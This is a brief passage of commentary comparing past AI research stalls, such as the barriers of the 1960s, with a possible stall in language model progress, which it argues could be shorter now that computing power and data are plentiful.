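The two readings of history also overlap more than they seem to. Researchers overcame the barriers of the 1960s by changing methods. If language models stall, the delay will last until researchers find something better. Last time that took decades, largely because computers were too slow and there was too little data to show that the alternative worked. Computing power and data are far less scarce today, so a stall could be much shorter.
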